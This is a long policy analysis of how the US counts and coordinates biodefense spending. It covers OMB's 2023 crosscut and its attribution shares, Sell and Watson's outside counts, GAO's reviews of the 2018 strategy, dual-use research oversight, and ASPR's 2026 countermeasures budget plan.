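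An aircraft's backups can also fail together. Downer, who studies how regulators think about redundancy, begins with a British Airways 747 that lost power from all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. In an organisation, people can also make backups less independent by relying on them. If each office assumes that the other will catch what it misses, both may check less carefully.

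Landau also wanted overlap because it lets people find out when they are wrong. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that a government should run competing strategies separately, as an experiment, because an organisation with the fewest possible parts can't detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's later post gives the example of rocket launches. The Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and SpaceX then showed that a company could do one for under $100 million.

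Similarly, a government with one programme for detecting outbreaks can't tell how many it missed, but a government with two independent programmes can estimate the number. If hospitals and sewage tests each find 80 outbreaks and 64 are on both lists, then the sewage tests found 80% of the outbreaks that hospitals found. They presumably found about 80% of all outbreaks too, which puts the total near 100. The two lists together contain 96, so about four went unnoticed.

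A central budget office that understands the value of redundancy can still choose to pay for it. McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961, introduced a system that compared all the armed services' programmes by purpose, and Acquisition Talk blamed it for eliminating useful duplication. A reader replied that the same system had produced the nuclear triad, which let the United States retaliate with bombers, land-based missiles or submarines. That was a slight exaggeration, since missile submarines were on patrol before McNamara took office, but his analysts did keep all three.

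Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, attacked efficiency more fiercely, and warned that in a very lean organisation one failed part can endanger the whole. Chrysler had built an assembly line that kept no stock of parts, and a strike soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that weren't on strike. But they accepted that spending on reliability has an optimum level. They wanted independent experts to look for places where a failure would be disastrous and add backups there. In the detection example, such experts would find the shared laboratory. The experts would have to examine both departments' programmes together, which the reformers also want, but they wouldn't need control of either budget.

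### Wildavsky on programme budgets and plans

McNamara's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) grouped spending by purpose, and in 1965 President Johnson told the civilian departments to adopt it. Wildavsky (1969), in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, argued that the system was discrediting the analysis it was meant to encourage. A programme budget requires a department to sort all its activities by objective and report on each. Wildavsky thought that nobody knew how to do this for most of government and that good analysts were scarce. Departments therefore produced many figures under vague headings that were little use to decision-makers. He considered defence a bad model for other departments because its analysts had spent years developing theories about their subject before the system began.

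Wildavsky wanted to separate analysis from the yearly budget and have analysts study a few important questions for officials who could act on the answers. For catastrophic risks, this would mean dropping the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's proposal to request data on every biodefense programme each year. A small team might instead spend several months studying whether two detection programmes should depend on one laboratory.

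Somebody still has to choose which questions to study, and without a list of programmes, nobody may know that two of them share a laboratory. Listing biodefense programmes is also a much smaller job than the one Wildavsky was attacking, which covered everything a department did. A rough list every few years, with detailed studies of a few items on it, would meet most of his objection.

His later argument applies to strategies as well as budgets. In *If Planning Is Everything, Maybe It's Nothing*, Wildavsky (1973) treated planning as an attempt to control the future through present acts. To succeed, planners must know which acts will produce the results they want and have enough power to make other people carry out those acts, often for years. Governments seldom have that knowledge or power. Defenders of planning can escape this objection by counting any sensible effort to look ahead as planning,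 but then the word covers nearly everything a government does, and nobody can tell whether planning has worked.

A strategy for all catastrophic risks would require knowledge of how to prevent events that have rarely or never happened, and power over departments, legislators and sometimes foreign governments. The CSIS working group saw the record of unfinished biodefense strategies as a reason to give a White House office more authority. Wildavsky might have concluded instead that such strategies require more than any office can deliver.

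Wildavsky judged plans by a demanding standard, whether they control the future. A plan can also be useful if it settles in advance which department decides to close the airports. Governments know more about some dangers than others, and they understand fairly well how to stockpile drugs or prepare hospitals. Wildavsky's argument is stronger against a thirty-year plan to prevent rare disasters than against an agreed division of labour.

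### Practical costs of a central system

A data call takes staff time, though probably not much compared with the sums involved. If 400 programmes each needed 20 hours a year to answer one, that would take 8,000 hours, or four or five people working for a year. The timing can matter more than the hours. Pew's questions reached some offices while they were responding to disasters, and US agencies have also said that biodefense reporting is a burden. During an outbreak, taking 20 hours from the only scientist who understands a programme could hinder the response.

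Central control also means that one political decision can harm many programmes. When the Trump administration closed the White House's biodefense directorate, departments kept their own programmes and appropriations. If the directorate had controlled those budgets, closing it could have left programmes in several departments with no one to defend them. But departments are less independent than they look, because they all answer to the same President and a government shutdown can disrupt many of them at once, just as the shared laboratory disabled both detection programmes.

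A published total may also be easier to cut. A finance minister who needs to save money could overlook 200 small programmes inside eight departments but will notice a single line of $30 billion, especially if there hasn't been a disaster lately. Supporters can use the total too, as the CSIS group did to publicise proposed cuts. Departments may relabel ordinary spending to count towards the total once it becomes popular. It's hard to say which of these effects would be strongest. But keeping spending obscure protects bad programmes along with good ones, and legislators are entitled to know what they are funding.

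Broad strategies tend to list programmes without ranking them. When many departments have to agree on a document, each has reason to insist that its own programmes are mentioned and to refuse last place. The easy compromise is to call everything a priority, and this becomes more tempting as the strategy covers more risks and departments. If the invented country's strategy described vaccines, hospitals, protective equipment and animal testing as equally essential, every department could cite it to support the same budget request it made last year. The government could try to force a ranking by asking each department what it would cut first if its money fell by 10%, but a shrewd department would name its most popular programme, knowing that the legislature would restore the money.

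## Whether spending with several purposes can be counted

Supporters and critics of a central budget office can agree that a government should know roughly what it spends on catastrophic risks. The figure is hard to get because most of the money goes to *dual-purpose programmes*, which serve both a security aim and an ordinary one. A public health laboratory may test a suspicious powder for anthrax, but it spends most days on food poisoning and measles. Counting its whole budget as biodefense would exaggerate what the country spends, while counting none of it would leave out a laboratory that the country would need in an attack.

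Outside researchers tried to count this money before the US government did. Watson and Watson wrote in 2017 that neither OMB nor Congress officially tracked health security programmes as a whole. They doubted that all the spending could be identified, but wanted each agency to label the relevant programmes in its annual budget so that OMB could add up the amounts. OMB did something similar in its January 2023 biodefense report, and faced most of the difficult choices involved in counting spending on any catastrophic risk.

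### How OMB built its total

To decide what to count as biodefense spending, OMB had departments identify every programme that advanced the goals of the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy or could be expected to. The second condition is broad, because almost any laboratory that studies infections could be expected to help in a pandemic. Sixteen departments and agencies reported a combined $11.273 billion in the request for fiscal 2023.

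OMB left out the $88.2 billion of mandatory requests, the COVID-19 supplementals, classified spending and some smaller mandatory sums that departments already had. Agriculture reported $129 million of these smaller sums, equal to more than a fifth of the $593 million the main table lists for it, but the amount appears only in a footnote. Separate columns would be clearer, like the one for supplemental funding in an older US table, *Homeland Security Mission Funding by Agency and Budget Account*.

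The officials also wanted to show what the money was for. Congress had supplied a list of functions, such as preparedness and recovery, and experts from several departments edited it. They dropped deterrence because it overlapped with other functions, and they merged bioforensics with attribution, which means finding out who was behind an attack. They defined the remaining eight functions by matching each one to numbered aims in the strategy's implementation plan. Some overlap remained. For example, three of the aims under prevention also appear under surveillance and detection.

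For each dual-purpose programme, officials then estimated an *attribution share*, the percentage of its budget that counts towards biodefense. If the programme served several functions, OMB divided the biodefense money equally among them.

Suppose an invented programme spends $200 million a year on public health laboratories, and officials decide that 30% of it is biodefense. Then $60 million counts towards the total. If the programme supports preparedness, response and surveillance, each function receives $20 million. Other shares give very different results:

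| Attribution share | Counted as biodefense | Credited to each of three functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $6.7 million |
| 30% | $60 million | $20 million |
| 100% | $200 million | $66.7 million |

The laboratories employ the same people and run the same tests in every row.

The equal split also introduces error. If $50 million of the $60 million goes on preparedness and $5 million on each of the other functions, the account understates preparedness by $30 million and shows four times the actual spending on response and surveillance. If the department decides next year that the programme also supports recovery, each function gets $15 million. Preparedness then seems to lose a quarter of its money, although nobody has cut its funding. OMB's rule does at least take little work to apply. The alternative is to ask hundreds of programme managers to divide their budgets by function,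 and they may not know the correct split either.

### Why there may be no correct share

Better records may not show what share of spending to attribute to each purpose. If staff at the invented laboratories spend 30% of their time on biodefense, dividing the spending by staff time would attribute $60 million to it. But ending that work might save only $20 million, because the programme would still need the buildings and most of the staff for everyday testing. A separate network for biodefense alone might cost $120 million if the country had no ordinary laboratories.

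All three figures are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A finance minister looking for savings needs the $20 million figure, while a minister who wants to know what protection would cost in a country without public health laboratories needs the $120 million figure. If Health counts by staff time and Agriculture counts by possible savings, the sum of their figures is hard to interpret. OMB published neither the shares nor the list of programmes behind its total, so outsiders can't tell whether it mixed methods in this way.

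OMB acknowledged that its list of functions was dated and overlapping, and that it did not match how agencies plan and spend their biodefense money. But OMB gave no range for the total, and readers can't easily estimate one because the range depends on whether the departments' errors cancel out.

Suppose there are 100 programmes of $200 million each, and the true share spent on biodefense is 30% in every one, for a total of $6 billion. If each estimate of that share is typically off by 10 percentage points, as often too high as too low, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by about $200 million, or 3%. But if every department claims 40% to look committed to biodefense, the total will be too high by $2 billion, or a third. An auditor could find out which case is closer to the truth by checking the shares of even a few large programmes.

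### Checking the breakdown by function

OMB's total is more reliable than its breakdown of what the money was for. These are OMB's figures for each function, with percentages worked out from them:

| Function | Request for fiscal 2023 ($ million) | Share of the whole total | Share of the categorised money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 5,861 | 52% | 70% |
| Response | 1,209 | 11% | 14% |
| Surveillance and detection | 635 | 6% | 8% |
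| Prevention | 264 | 2% | 3% |
| Recovery | 204 | 2% | 2% |
| Threat awareness | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| Mitigation | 1 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Bioforensics and attribution | – | – | – |
| Not categorized | 2,898 | 26% | |

OMB wrote in its summary that about 90% of the money supported preparedness, response, or surveillance and detection. Those three functions account for $7.705 billion, which is 92% of the money OMB categorised but only 68% of the whole. OMB also put prevention at 6%, which doesn't match its share of either total. Surveillance and detection makes up 6% of the whole, so somebody may have read the wrong line. Officials would probably have noticed the error if they had been using the breakdown to set budgets.

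The dash beside bioforensics and attribution is also odd. The FBI reported $79 million of biodefense funding, and it's hard to believe that none of this, or of any other agency's funding, was for investigating attacks. More likely, OMB put the money under other functions or could not categorise it.

Because a quarter of the money is uncategorised, prevention could account for anywhere from $264 million to $3.162 billion, or 2% to 28% of the total. The table is therefore weak evidence that the government neglects prevention. But preparedness must be the largest function, assuming the equal split hasn't badly distorted the figures. Even if all the uncategorised money belonged to response, response would have $4.107 billion, well short of the $5.861 billion for preparedness.

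### An outside count with the judgement left visible

Ten years before OMB's report, Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* counted $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in the budget request for fiscal 2014. Sell and Watson worked from the agencies' published budgets and asked officials about the gaps. They counted every programme on their list at full cost rather than estimating what share to attribute to biodefense. They then separated programmes that also had other goals from those that existed only to protect civilians against deliberate biological attack, which made the dual-purpose money easier to see.

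Dual-purpose programmes accounted for $5.86 billion, or 88% of the total. They included grants to prepare hospitals for many kinds of disaster, research on infectious disease at NIH, and National Guard teams that respond to attacks and accidents. Only $835 million went to programmes solely for biodefense, such as BioWatch. At HHS, programmes solely for biodefense accounted for $255 million of the $4.1 billion.

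Anyone who doubts the total can test it by changing how much of the dual-purpose money is counted. Counting all of it gives $6.7 billion, counting half gives about $3.8 billion, and counting none gives $0.8 billion. The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, although all three come from the same budgets. Neither extreme is very plausible, because better-prepared hospitals would help in an attack, which the total is meant to cover, but also in an earthquake, which it is not. A government could still publish both extremes, with its best estimate in between, to show readers how much the total depends on judgement.

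Sell and Watson's rule for what to include was rather all-or-nothing. They excluded general disaster programmes that didn't mention biodefense in their mission or description, along with funding solely for pandemic influenza. A department could therefore move a whole programme in or out of the count by rewriting its description. Sell and Watson also warned that some agencies had merged biodefense programmes into larger budget lines. If a $10 million programme is merged into a $50 million line and researchers can no longer separate it, they may have to count the full $50 million, and biodefense spending would appear to grow fivefold.

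Money that moves from one fund or office to another can also be counted twice. Congress put $2.175 billion into the reserve for Project BioShield in fiscal 2009, and Sell and Watson counted the full amount in that year. They also counted the yearly budget of BARDA, the HHS office that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for health emergencies, even though BARDA had been drawing on the same reserve. Their long-run total therefore seems to count some of the money twice, once when it entered the reserve and again when BARDA received it. They published a second total without the reserve, which avoids the double counting but leaves out the vaccines that officials bought directly from the reserve. OMB did not explain how it handled such transfers in its own count.

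The BioShield reserve also makes the totals for individual years misleading. Sell and Watson's total rises from $5.5 billion in 2008 to $8.2 billion in 2009 and falls to $5.7 billion in 2010, but the government spent the reserve over several years.

Such qualifications are easily lost when others repeat a total. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an article about the growing role of drugs and vaccines in security policy, put US investment in civilian biodefense research since 2001 at about $79 billion. Sell and Watson's total for fiscal 2001 to 2014 is $78.8 billion. If the article's figure came from theirs, its meaning had changed. Their total covered stockpiles and hospital grants as well as research, the figure for its last year was only a request, and only $13.9 billion was for programmes solely for biodefense.

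### When the categories change

The researchers soon replaced their categories. From fiscal 2015 the yearly papers covered all of health security, and *Federal Funding for Health Security in FY2016* (Boddie, Sell and Watson, 2015) sorted the programmes into five groups: biodefense, radiological and nuclear, chemical, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and multiple hazards and general preparedness. The count now included pandemic influenza, and the hospital grants moved from biodefense to the multiple-hazard group.

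Depending on which figures are compared, funding seems to have either fallen or risen sharply between 2014 and 2017, and most of either change comes from the new categories. Watson and Watson estimated a total of $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017, with about 13% of it, or roughly $1.7 billion, for biosecurity against bioterrorism. That $1.7 billion is about three-quarters less than the $6.69 billion for biodefense in 2014, but the 2017 total is nearly double the 2014 figure.

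The new system was probably an improvement. A hospital that is ready for a large number of casualties can help after an attack, an epidemic or a chemical leak, and calling this preparation a multiple-hazard programme is more honest than inventing a percentage for each hazard. But more than half of the money went into this category, so the account couldn't show how much protection the country was buying against any particular danger.

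A government could count spending with several purposes more easily in one account for all catastrophic risks than in a separate account for each. With separate accounts, officials would have to divide the hospitals' budget among pandemics, nuclear accidents and chemical attacks, or else count it three times. With one account, they would still have to decide how much of the budget was for catastrophes rather than everyday medicine, but they could count that part once.

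The same research group's announcements also show how easily people can confuse a budget request with the funding Congress later approves. Watson and Watson reported that the request for fiscal 2017 would cut health security by almost $800 million, to the $12.9 billion mentioned above. In June 2017, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017) put funding for 2017 at $13.71 billion and reported that the new request would cut it by 9%, to $12.45 billion. The following year, the Center's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) described a request for $13.6 billion as a cut of $636 million, which puts funding for 2018 at about $14.2 billion.

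Funding seems to have risen by about half a billion dollars between 2017 and 2018, even though the headlines showed a cut every year, unless the researchers changed their list of programmes. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson 2018) updated the actual amounts for every year from 2010 to 2017 to keep the older figures accurate. An official account should do the same, since otherwise it will accumulate old requests that Congress never approved.

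### Research that can raise the risk it is meant to reduce

Attribution shares deal with programmes that reduce a risk and also serve other purposes. They don't help with *dual-use research*, whose results can protect people but can also be misused to harm them. An experiment that makes a virus more contagious might make a pandemic more likely, unlike a laboratory's measles tests.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) examined what people often call gain-of-function research of concern, in which scientists change a microbe's traits in ways that could increase the risk of illness or death in humans. In two 2012 studies, researchers modified the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. They identified mutations that might let the virus spread between people, which could help scientists watch for those mutations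 in nature. The findings could also interest someone who wanted to build a weapon, and the modified virus could escape from a lab.

Experts disagree about the benefits. Of the eight GAO interviewed, seven thought such research had advanced scientific knowledge, although one of them called the advances incremental. Four thought it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. There was much wider agreement that the research can be dangerous. GAO found no consensus that it had ever caused an outbreak, though one expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

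A biodefense account can't show this disagreement. Suppose a $2 million grant pays for research on how bird flu spreads. If the findings save an average of 50 lives a year by improving preparations for natural pandemics, and the risk of an accident adds an average of 20 deaths a year, the grant saves a net 30 lives a year. If the sceptics are right and the findings save only 5, the grant causes a net 15 deaths a year. The account records $2 million for biodefense in both cases. Lowering the attribution share to 50% would change the entry to $1 million, but the entry still wouldn't show whether the grant did more good than harm.

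A small amount of spending on safety can have a large effect. If another $200,000 for better containment halves the danger of an accident, it saves 10 lives a year, but it looks like a minor item beside the grant. The total can also mislead when research stops. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research under an executive order. If officials had been counting that research as biodefense, the total would have fallen and a reader might have concluded that the country was less safe, although people who think the research is reckless would say it was safer.

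Even the amount of such research is hard to find. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the dangerous microbes and toxins that federal dual-use policies cover. Projects are counted for using a listed microbe or toxin, and those that last several years are counted again each year, so the figure isn't a count of dangerous experiments.

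HHS publishes some information about the most worrying cases. Its website lists four projects that NIH had referred for a special departmental review as of July 2025. Researchers changed or dropped parts of three, and the fourth received no funding. HHS agencies also report regularly to a White House adviser on how many projects used the listed microbes or toxins, how many might produce certain dangerous effects, how many met the definition of dual-use research of concern, and what the agencies did about the risks. The agencies don't publish these reports. FDA officials explained that they weren't required to publish such information, while ASPR and CDC officials said they would support sharing some of it.

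GAO recommended that HHS publish the number of projects, the results of its reviews, and the steps that agencies and researchers took to reduce the risks. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. None of these items is an amount of money, so even if HHS follows the recommendation, the public will not learn what the projects cost.

The cost of overseeing this research is no easier to find. The main US regulator is the Federal Select Agent Program, through which HHS and the Agriculture Department jointly control how laboratories handle especially dangerous microbes and toxins. Sell and Watson's tables include the CDC's part of the program in a $166 million line for fiscal 2014 that also covers disease surveillance and a laboratory network. The Agriculture Department's part had its own $3 million line as late as fiscal 2007, but that line then disappears from the tables, although the programme continued.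 General administrative budgets presumably pay the scientists and officials who review individual projects, many of whom work for universities.

An account could handle this better if officials marked the grants that went through dual-use review and listed the cost of oversight separately. Legislators could then see whether a government doubling its research on dangerous viruses was also paying for more inspectors. They still couldn't work out the net effect on risk, which depends on how likely an accident is and how useful the findings turn out to be. AI research that makes systems both safer and more capable raises a similar problem.

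Ordinary prevention programmes are also hard to judge from spending. *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity*, an account of regional talks, called meaningful measures of success in preventing a major outbreak "virtually impossible to create". Governments may cut a successful programme because nothing has happened and the danger seems to have passed. A spending account might show the cut, but it couldn't show that the programme had been working.

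### What an uncertain account is good for

A doubtful attribution share does little to distort a spending trend if officials keep using the same share. If the hypothetical laboratory programme shrinks from $200 million to $150 million, the amount counted as biodefense falls by a quarter whether the share is 10%, 30% or 100%.

A total for many programmes is less straightforward, because dual-purpose and purely biodefense budgets can move in different directions. In Sell and Watson's figures, excluding BioShield, funding for purely biodefense programmes fell by 1% from fiscal 2008 to 2009, while funding for dual-purpose programmes rose by 11%. Total funding grew by 10% if all the dual-purpose money is counted, and by about 8% if 30% of it is counted. The total falls only if almost none of the dual-purpose money is counted. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that funding grew, unless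 the increase came from merging budget lines.

It's safer still to follow particular programmes over time. *Public Health Preparedness Funding* (Watson, Watson and Sell 2017) did this for key HHS preparedness programmes from 2001 to 2017. Sell and Watson had already found that the fiscal 2014 request would leave the CDC's support for state and local preparedness 30% below its 2002 level, and hospital preparedness 46% below its 2006 level. The large drop in hospital funding is clear without an attribution share. The comparison wouldn't show whether hospitals were less prepared, since they might have bought most of their equipment in the early years.

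These comparisons depend on keeping the definitions fixed, but OMB announced that its later reports would use new ones from the 2022 biodefense strategy. The change was reasonable because OMB considered its first list of functions poor. Officials can keep the years comparable by counting one year under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of any change in reported spending comes from the new definitions.

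An imprecise account can also show budget examiners where to ask questions. In OMB's table, the State Department's biodefense funding rises from $61 million in 2022 to $314 million in the 2023 request. An examiner wouldn't need exact attribution shares to find that surprising. The department might be planning much more biodefense work, or it might have started counting programmes that it left out before, and the examiner could ask which.

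Such figures are much worse for setting spending targets. If a government ordered every department to increase its biodefense spending by a third, the department with the $200 million laboratory programme could comply by raising the share it attributes to biodefense from 30% to 40%. That would add $20 million to the account without paying for any extra tests. Officials could make this harder by fixing the shares for several years and having an auditor approve any changes. Even then, a department could rewrite the descriptions of its other programmes so that more of them counted as biodefense.

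## What a strategy and an account changed in US biodefense

Between 2016 and 2022, the United States adopted much of what biodefense reformers had asked for. Congress ordered a national strategy, the White House published one in 2018 and another in 2022, and a second law required a yearly account of biodefense spending. This is the closest thing to a real test of the reformers' idea, though an imperfect one, because COVID-19 arrived about a year and a half after the first strategy and the presidency changed hands in 2021 and 2025.

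Writing a strategy was probably the easy part of reforming US biodefense. In *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense described the 2018 strategy as the most notable case of the government taking its advice, but complained that officials had ignored or only partly addressed most of its other recommendations before the pandemic.

### A process for turning the strategy into budgets

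An act signed on 23 December 2016 required the Defense, Health, Homeland Security and Agriculture departments to write a national biodefense strategy together. The White House published it on 18 September 2018, with a presidential memorandum on how to carry it out. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined the strategy, which covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in one document and had five goals and more than 240 activities.

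The memorandum set up a yearly process. Each department would first list all its biodefense programmes. A Biodefense Coordination Team at HHS, with staff from more than a dozen agencies, would search the lists for gaps, shortfalls and redundancies. Senior officials and the National Security Advisor would then agree on joint guidance, which departments would consider when they wrote their budget requests. A Steering Committee of eight department and agency heads, chaired by the HHS Secretary, would oversee the process and try to reach decisions by consensus.

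On paper this is close to the Commission's design, except at the last step, where departments had to consider the guidance but didn't have to follow it unless OMB insisted.

GAO interviewed officials at all eight agencies during the first year, and most liked the process. Officials at six agencies called the method for finding gaps somewhat well designed, and those at the other two called it very well designed. They valued having, for the first time, a picture of every federal biodefense programme and a forum for discussing who should do what. Officials at three agencies thought this strategy would succeed where earlier ones had failed because its priorities would drive budgets. But the process hadn't yet produced a decision, and officials at every agency warned that it was too early to know whether it would work.

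Officials at four agencies said that, in the first round of data collection, agencies without a budget line for biodefense struggled to work out how much they spent on it. The Coordination Team had sent out advice on estimating percentages, but officials at two agencies still found it hard to separate biodefense from preparations for chemical or nuclear attacks, or for disasters in general. One agency had given the job to programme managers who didn't know enough about budgets, and had to bring in staff from its comptroller's office. Some officials worried that later rounds would use the first year's figures as a baseline and carry their errors forward.

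Nobody had settled how to use the figures, a problem that better figures wouldn't have solved. The memorandum didn't define "gap" or "redundancy", and HHS had no written method for finding either. Officials at four agencies didn't know how the team would use their answers to set priorities. The team also had no guidance on how to count what could be done by states, hospitals and companies, which own much of what the country would need in an outbreak. A low federal figure for hospital preparation, for example, could mean that hospitals were unprepared or that they were paying for the work themselves.

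The most serious weakness was the lack of rules for moving money between departments. GAO found no clear process for deciding on such a transfer and nobody clearly responsible for enforcing one. Officials at four agencies said the Steering Committee had no authority over how agencies divided their resources. Officials at only one of the eight agencies thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities when they found a gap. When GAO asked HHS for specific rules, HHS pointed to two presidential memoranda, neither of which contained the steps. In the invented country with three departments, a committee like this could agree that animal testing was the top priority and still have no way to take 10 million from Defence to pay for it.

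HHS asked Congress for $5 million in fiscal 2020 to administer the strategy and didn't get it. The departments' roles, milestones and measures of success were due within 120 days of the strategy's release, but National Security Council staff still hadn't approved them in January 2020, about sixteen months after the release. Officials at two agencies blamed staff turnover at the Council for a loss of momentum.

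### What became of GAO's recommendations

HHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations but, according to GAO's later record, carried out only one. In August 2020 the Coordination Team adopted a written procedure for choosing priorities, in which members proposed recommendations, discussed them and ranked them by a weighted vote. Charters set out what each group did, and the Steering Committee reviewed and approved the results.

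This answered GAO's complaint that agencies had no agreed way to make decisions. A vote at least produces a ranking, which broad strategies usually lack. But members could vote for their own agencies' programmes, and a department that lost the vote still controlled its budget.

GAO closed the other three recommendations as "no longer valid". It had asked the team to plan for the change in working habits, write down its methods of analysis, and work out what staff and money it needed, but the October 2022 strategy abolished the team before it had done so. By February 2024 HHS had told GAO that it no longer had the authority to act on the first two recommendations, and GAO found that nobody else had inherited the team's responsibilities. On the third, HHS argued that the new process would need fewer resources. HHS had asked for money for its own work but had never set out what the other agencies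 needed, even though many had said they were short of staff.

Readers of GAO's records could easily mistake these closures for progress. In February 2022, GAO told Congress that 25 of its 29 earlier biodefense recommendations were still open. It has since closed another recommendation, made in 2021, to define what the country needs to be able to do in a major biological incident. GAO closed it because it was addressed to officials working through the same abolished bodies, so the country may still not have defined those needs.

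The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) came with a presidential memorandum that moved leadership out of HHS. The homeland security news site HSToday reported that the National Security Advisor would oversee the departments, which would have to prioritise biodefense in their budgets. This addressed the old complaint that HHS had no authority over other departments. But a requirement to prioritise biodefense doesn't specify what each department should rank below it, or which biodefense programmes should lose money to others.

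White House leadership also depends on the President. In 2022, Congress required a separate White House pandemic office. In April 2024, Donald Trump said he would probably disband the office if he won the election, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). The next month, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) was still suggesting a hearing on how to set the office up for success.

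### The yearly account that Congress ordered

Section 363 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 was meant to supply the budget side of the reform. It requires OMB, in consultation with HHS, to analyse all federal biodefense programmes and develop an integrated budget submission for every fiscal year from 2023. OMB reprinted the section in its January 2023 report, so the duty is easy to compare with what OMB delivered:

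| What section 363 requires | What OMB delivered |
|---|---|
| An analysis sent to Congress with the President's budget | A report dated more than nine months after the budget |
| Mandatory and discretionary funds, by agency and by function | Both breakdowns for discretionary funds, but none by function for mandatory funds |
| A detailed explanation of how each programme serves the strategy | A list matching broad functions to the strategy's goals, with no list of programmes |
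| An integrated budget submission | A count of what departments had already requested |
| A new analysis every year | One public report, for fiscal 2023 |

Because of the delay, Congress couldn't use the report for the budget it described. The President's budget for fiscal 2023 came out in late March 2022, and that year's appropriations became law on 29 December. OMB finished its analysis before that law passed but dated the report January 2023. A late budget doesn't excuse OMB's delay, because under section 363 the analysis is due when the budget actually goes to Congress, so OMB gets more time. Late budgets are common, and CSIS's *Long Wait for FY 2026 Budget Could Hinder Congressional Consideration* notes that the last one to arrive on time was for fiscal 2016.

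No public report can be found for any fiscal year from 2024 to 2027, which is harder to excuse than a late and incomplete first attempt. The duty to report is in the U.S. Code under the heading *Biodefense analysis and budget submission* and has no end date.

Each of those years had a President's budget that the analysis could have accompanied. OMB sent Congress the fiscal 2026 budget on 30 May 2025, according to the House Appropriations Committee (2025). The fiscal 2027 request was public by early May 2026, when the Alliance for Biosecurity (2026), an industry group, published its response.

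OMB may have sent later analyses to Congress without publishing them, but even specialists seem to be relying on the old one. In September 2025, Asha George, the executive director of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, told a House subcommittee about the crosscut OMB produced in 2023 and used its figures for fiscal 2022 (George 2025, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism*). She would presumably have used newer figures if she had had them.

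### The countermeasures budget of July 2026

A narrower account, covering *medical countermeasures*, has appeared more often. These are the vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment that a country uses in a health emergency. A separate law requires ASPR to publish a five-year budget plan for them by 15 March each year. ASPR met that deadline with its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024), but published the next edition 28 months later, in July 2026.

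ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates a need of $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029 and a funding gap of $33.5 billion. These figures cover four HHS agencies (NIH, the CDC, the FDA and ASPR) and exclude the Defense Department's countermeasures, mandatory funding and supplemental funding.

ASPR built the total from three kinds of number. The figures for 2025 are what Congress voted, and those for 2026 are labelled as what the President requested. The figures for 2027 to 2029 are the agencies' professional judgement of their needs, made "without regard to competing priorities". ASPR then worked out what the agencies would get if funding stayed at the 2026 level through 2029, and subtracted that from the need:

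| | Five-year need ($ billion) | With flat funding ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 | 83% |
| National stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3% |
| NIH | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 1% |
| FDA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 | 100% |

BARDA and the stockpile both belong to ASPR, so the agency that compiled the budget accounts for about 96% of the gap.

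The five-year total makes the proposed increase look more gradual than it is. For the first two years, ASPR counted the money voted or requested as the need, so there is no gap between funding and need apart from an $11 million discrepancy in the CDC's figures. All the growth comes in the last three years. Spending would triple from $6.7 billion in 2026 to $20.3 billion in 2027, and BARDA's part would rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion. Fiscal 2027 began less than three months after ASPR published the plan. It's hard to imagine any agency spending nearly eight times as much money well at such short notice.

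The baseline was also out of date. In July, ASPR still measured the gap from the President's request for fiscal 2026, although Congress had finished that year's health bill in February and the fiscal 2027 request had been public for at least two months. The plan therefore didn't show Congress how far the latest law or the latest request fell short of the need.

### Why a list of needs doesn't set priorities

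A professional judgement budget can still show members of Congress what the experts wanted. ASPR also explained what its figures were and warned that they were no substitute for the President's budget. Readers go wrong when they treat the gap as a guide to where money should go.

One difficulty is that the agencies estimated need differently. BARDA assumed it would have enough money to address every threat Homeland Security had formally identified and to meet the goals of a national influenza plan. NIH started from its 2024 spending and mostly added inflation. The stockpile's managers cut their earlier estimates for four products, partly because they were out of line with what Congress had approved in the past. The FDA supposedly assumed 3% growth in each of the last three years, but the table lists $234 million for every year.

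BARDA accounts for 83% of the gap partly because it interpreted the question ambitiously. ASPR admits that the stockpile's managers didn't estimate the cost of everything they are meant to hold. If they had, the stockpile's gap would be larger.

The way ASPR treated NIH may distort the shares further. NIH added $1.69 billion a year for rapid-response research and described the addition as professional judgement. Because the addition starts in 2026, the baseline year, it counts in both the need and the flat funding and creates almost no gap. If the President never requested that money, taking it out of the baseline would add about $5 billion to NIH's gap for 2027 to 2029. BARDA's share of the total gap would then fall to about 72%, even though its own budget and estimate would not change.

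Suppose Congress provided $10 billion of the $33.5 billion and divided it in proportion to each agency's gap. BARDA would get $8.3 billion and the CDC about $333 million. By doubling its estimate of its own gap, the CDC would have nearly doubled its funding, to about $644 million.

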